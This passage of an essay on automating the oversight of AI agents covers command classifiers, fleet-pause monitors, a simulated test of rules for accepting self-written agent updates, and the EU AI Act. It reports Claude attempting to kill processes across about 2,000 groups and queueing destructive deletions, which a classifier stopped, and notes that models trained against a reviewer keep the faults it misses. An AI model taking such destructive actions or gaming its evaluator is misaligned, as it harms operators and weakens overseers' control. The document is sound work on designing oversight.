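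Blocking a command is the easiest task to automate because, as Anthropic points out, a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. Wrong approvals are the danger, so Anthropic has put some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, into a category that the classifier should never approve. A user who wants such an action has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

Pausing a fleet needs more care. Suppose a monitor checks the fleet once an hour and falsely reports an emergency in 0.1% of checks, which is a lower false positive rate than the classifier's 0.4%. It would cause about nine false pauses a year. If there is one real emergency a year, only about 10% of the monitor's alarms are correct. This may still be acceptable. If a false pause costs $10,000, automatic pauses are worthwhile if they prevent more than about $88,000 of damage in the real emergency.

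However, stopping many programs at once can itself cause a disaster. Anthropic reports that Claude once tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs. It had also lined up deletions that would have ended training work on hundreds of specialised chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Software that can stop a whole fleet needs similar powers, though Claude was not acting as an overseer in this case. A safer design would automatically pause a small share of the agents, or cut off only their access to outside systems, and call someone who can extend the pause within minutes. A full shutdown would still be possible. If an attack could spread before that person can respond, the company should decide in advance when the software may pause everything.

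When a developer trains a model on a monitor's verdicts, one mistake can affect everything the model does afterwards. Training a model to satisfy a reviewer tends to leave the faults that the reviewer is least likely to catch, an argument Bowkis and colleagues make about research agents and human judges. The developer could return to an earlier version, but only after discovering the problem in some other way. The separate check is therefore necessary, and its results should not influence the training either.

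Nobody can measure how often safety assessments wrongly approve a dangerous model, because there have been too few decisions and the worst outcome may happen only once. People and AI judges may both misjudge the evidence, but an AI judge may also share mistakes with the AI agents that produced it. Speed matters less here than in the other three tasks, because a company releases a new model at most a few times a month. A few extra days of review per release add far less delay in total than a few extra seconds on every command.

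### A simulated test of a stricter rule

Accepting an update that an agent wrote for itself is like releasing a new model on a small scale. In November 2026, Lonkar used a statistical simulation, with no real agents, to compare two rules for deciding whether to accept such updates.

Each run contained ten updates, each equally likely to be good or harmful. Performance scores ranged from 0 to 1. A good update raised the score by 0.25, and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10. Both rules accepted an update only if it seemed to raise the score by at least 0.05 after allowing for chance. The naive rule used the automatic evaluator's scores without correction. The stricter rule also compared some of those scores with the results of a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of human judges, and subtracted the largest plausible bias given that comparison.

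When the evaluator overrated every update by 0.25, harmful updates seemed to raise the score by 0.15, and the naive rule accepted at least one of them in 2,997 of 3,000 runs. About three runs in 3,000 should contain no harmful updates by chance, so the rule probably accepted a harmful update in every run that had one. It did equally badly with 5,000 test results per update and with 80,000, because more results from a biased evaluator do not remove the bias. The stricter rule accepted no harmful updates.

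This contrast depends on the size of the bias. When the evaluator overrated updates by only 0.10, harmful updates seemed to make no difference, and both rules rejected them.

The stricter rule also rejected some improvements. With 5,000 test results and 5,000 comparisons for each update, it accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates, depending on the bias. With 20,000 of each, it accepted them all. If people spend five minutes on each comparison, 20,000 comparisons take about 1,700 hours, which few companies would spend on one update. The comparisons take much less time when a computer can check the answers.

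Lonkar also tested the rule when its main assumption, that the comparisons are representative, was false. The comparisons showed a bias of 0.05 when the real bias was 0.25. The stricter rule then accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 runs, even with 100,000 results and 100,000 comparisons. A company could make the same mistake by checking its evaluator on last year's tasks.

Another part of the proposal guards against a gradual decline in safety. If a company allows each update to lower a safety score by one point and compares each version only with the one before, 20 updates can lower the score by 20 points without breaking the rule. Lonkar compares every update with the same fixed version, so the total loss stays within one point. Updates that pass go through a limited trial, during which the agent may not change itself again. Restoring the old version afterwards does not undo anything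 the agent did to outside systems during the trial.

### Objections

Delaying automation until it meets set conditions can do harm by keeping worse oversight in place. Suppose a company spends three months checking the six conditions, and its agents attempt 1,000 clearly dangerous commands in that time. At the rates in Anthropic's August study, human reviewers would let through 864 of them and the classifier would let through 110, so waiting would let through about 750 more.

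But the company can start with partial automation, letting the classifier block commands from the first day while people still have to approve everything else. In Anthropic's study, that combination would have been slightly safer than the classifier alone. The company can use the three months to find out whether the classifier is good enough to approve commands alone. Until then, users still have to answer the prompts, and some will switch off the checks.

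People also cannot approve each response when the systems they oversee act within seconds, as when PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. A company can still meet the six conditions, because it can do so before anything goes wrong. Software that has to act at once should choose the response that is easiest to reverse, such as blocking a command, and leave permanent shutdowns to a person. The company can sometimes slow the agent down too, for example by delaying every deletion by 48 hours. For work that cannot wait, such as defence against a fast cyberattack, the company has to accept more wrong actions or do without the agent.

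Companies should test human reviewers and software on the same planted cases and use whichever does better. Few companies know how many dangerous actions their human reviewers miss, and those that find out may be shocked. Some people complain that software must meet a standard nobody applies to people, but that is a good reason to test both rather than drop the tests. If both do badly, the company should restrict what the agent can do.

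The objection that nobody can properly verify some of the conditions is harder to answer. Dai and colleagues calculate a limit on how often their repair software should fail, but they assume that the software's past records cover the situations it will face in future, which they admit is unverifiable in practice. Lonkar's unrepresentative comparisons show how badly such an assumption can fail. A company that passes its own tests might then automate more than it would have dared to without them.

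Engineers can test a rate limit by trying to exceed it and an undo by carrying it out, but they can never be sure that the planted cases used to measure error rates resemble the next real one. A company that doubts its error rates should therefore rely more on low limits and a tested undo. If neither can contain the damage, it should not let software decide. The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the overseer or the agents, because either change can alter the error rates and the base rate.

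### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice when they malfunction, and override or reverse their output. People must also be able to stop the system in a safe state, which matters for agents because a sudden stop can leave work half-finished. Oversight measures must match the system's risks and autonomy.

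These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

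Article 14 of the EU AI Act overlaps with some of the six conditions, especially those on undoing a system's actions and having humans to fall back on. But it sets no maximum miss rate and does not require anyone to rehearse undoing a system's actions or to limit how fast it acts. Before anyone acts on a remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm the match, though law enforcement and border control may be exempt. Two reviewers may not be enough if they make the same mistakes, as the ETS English tests showed.

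Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of this duty on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggested that awareness may not be enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises the bias. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by measuring how many planted errors overseers catch, instead of trying to judge their awareness.

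Article 14 would probably not cover most of the AI overseers discussed here, even after 2027, because checking a coding agent's commands is not in itself a high-risk use under the Act. IMDA's framework covers such agents directly and recommends more specific safeguards, but following it is voluntary.
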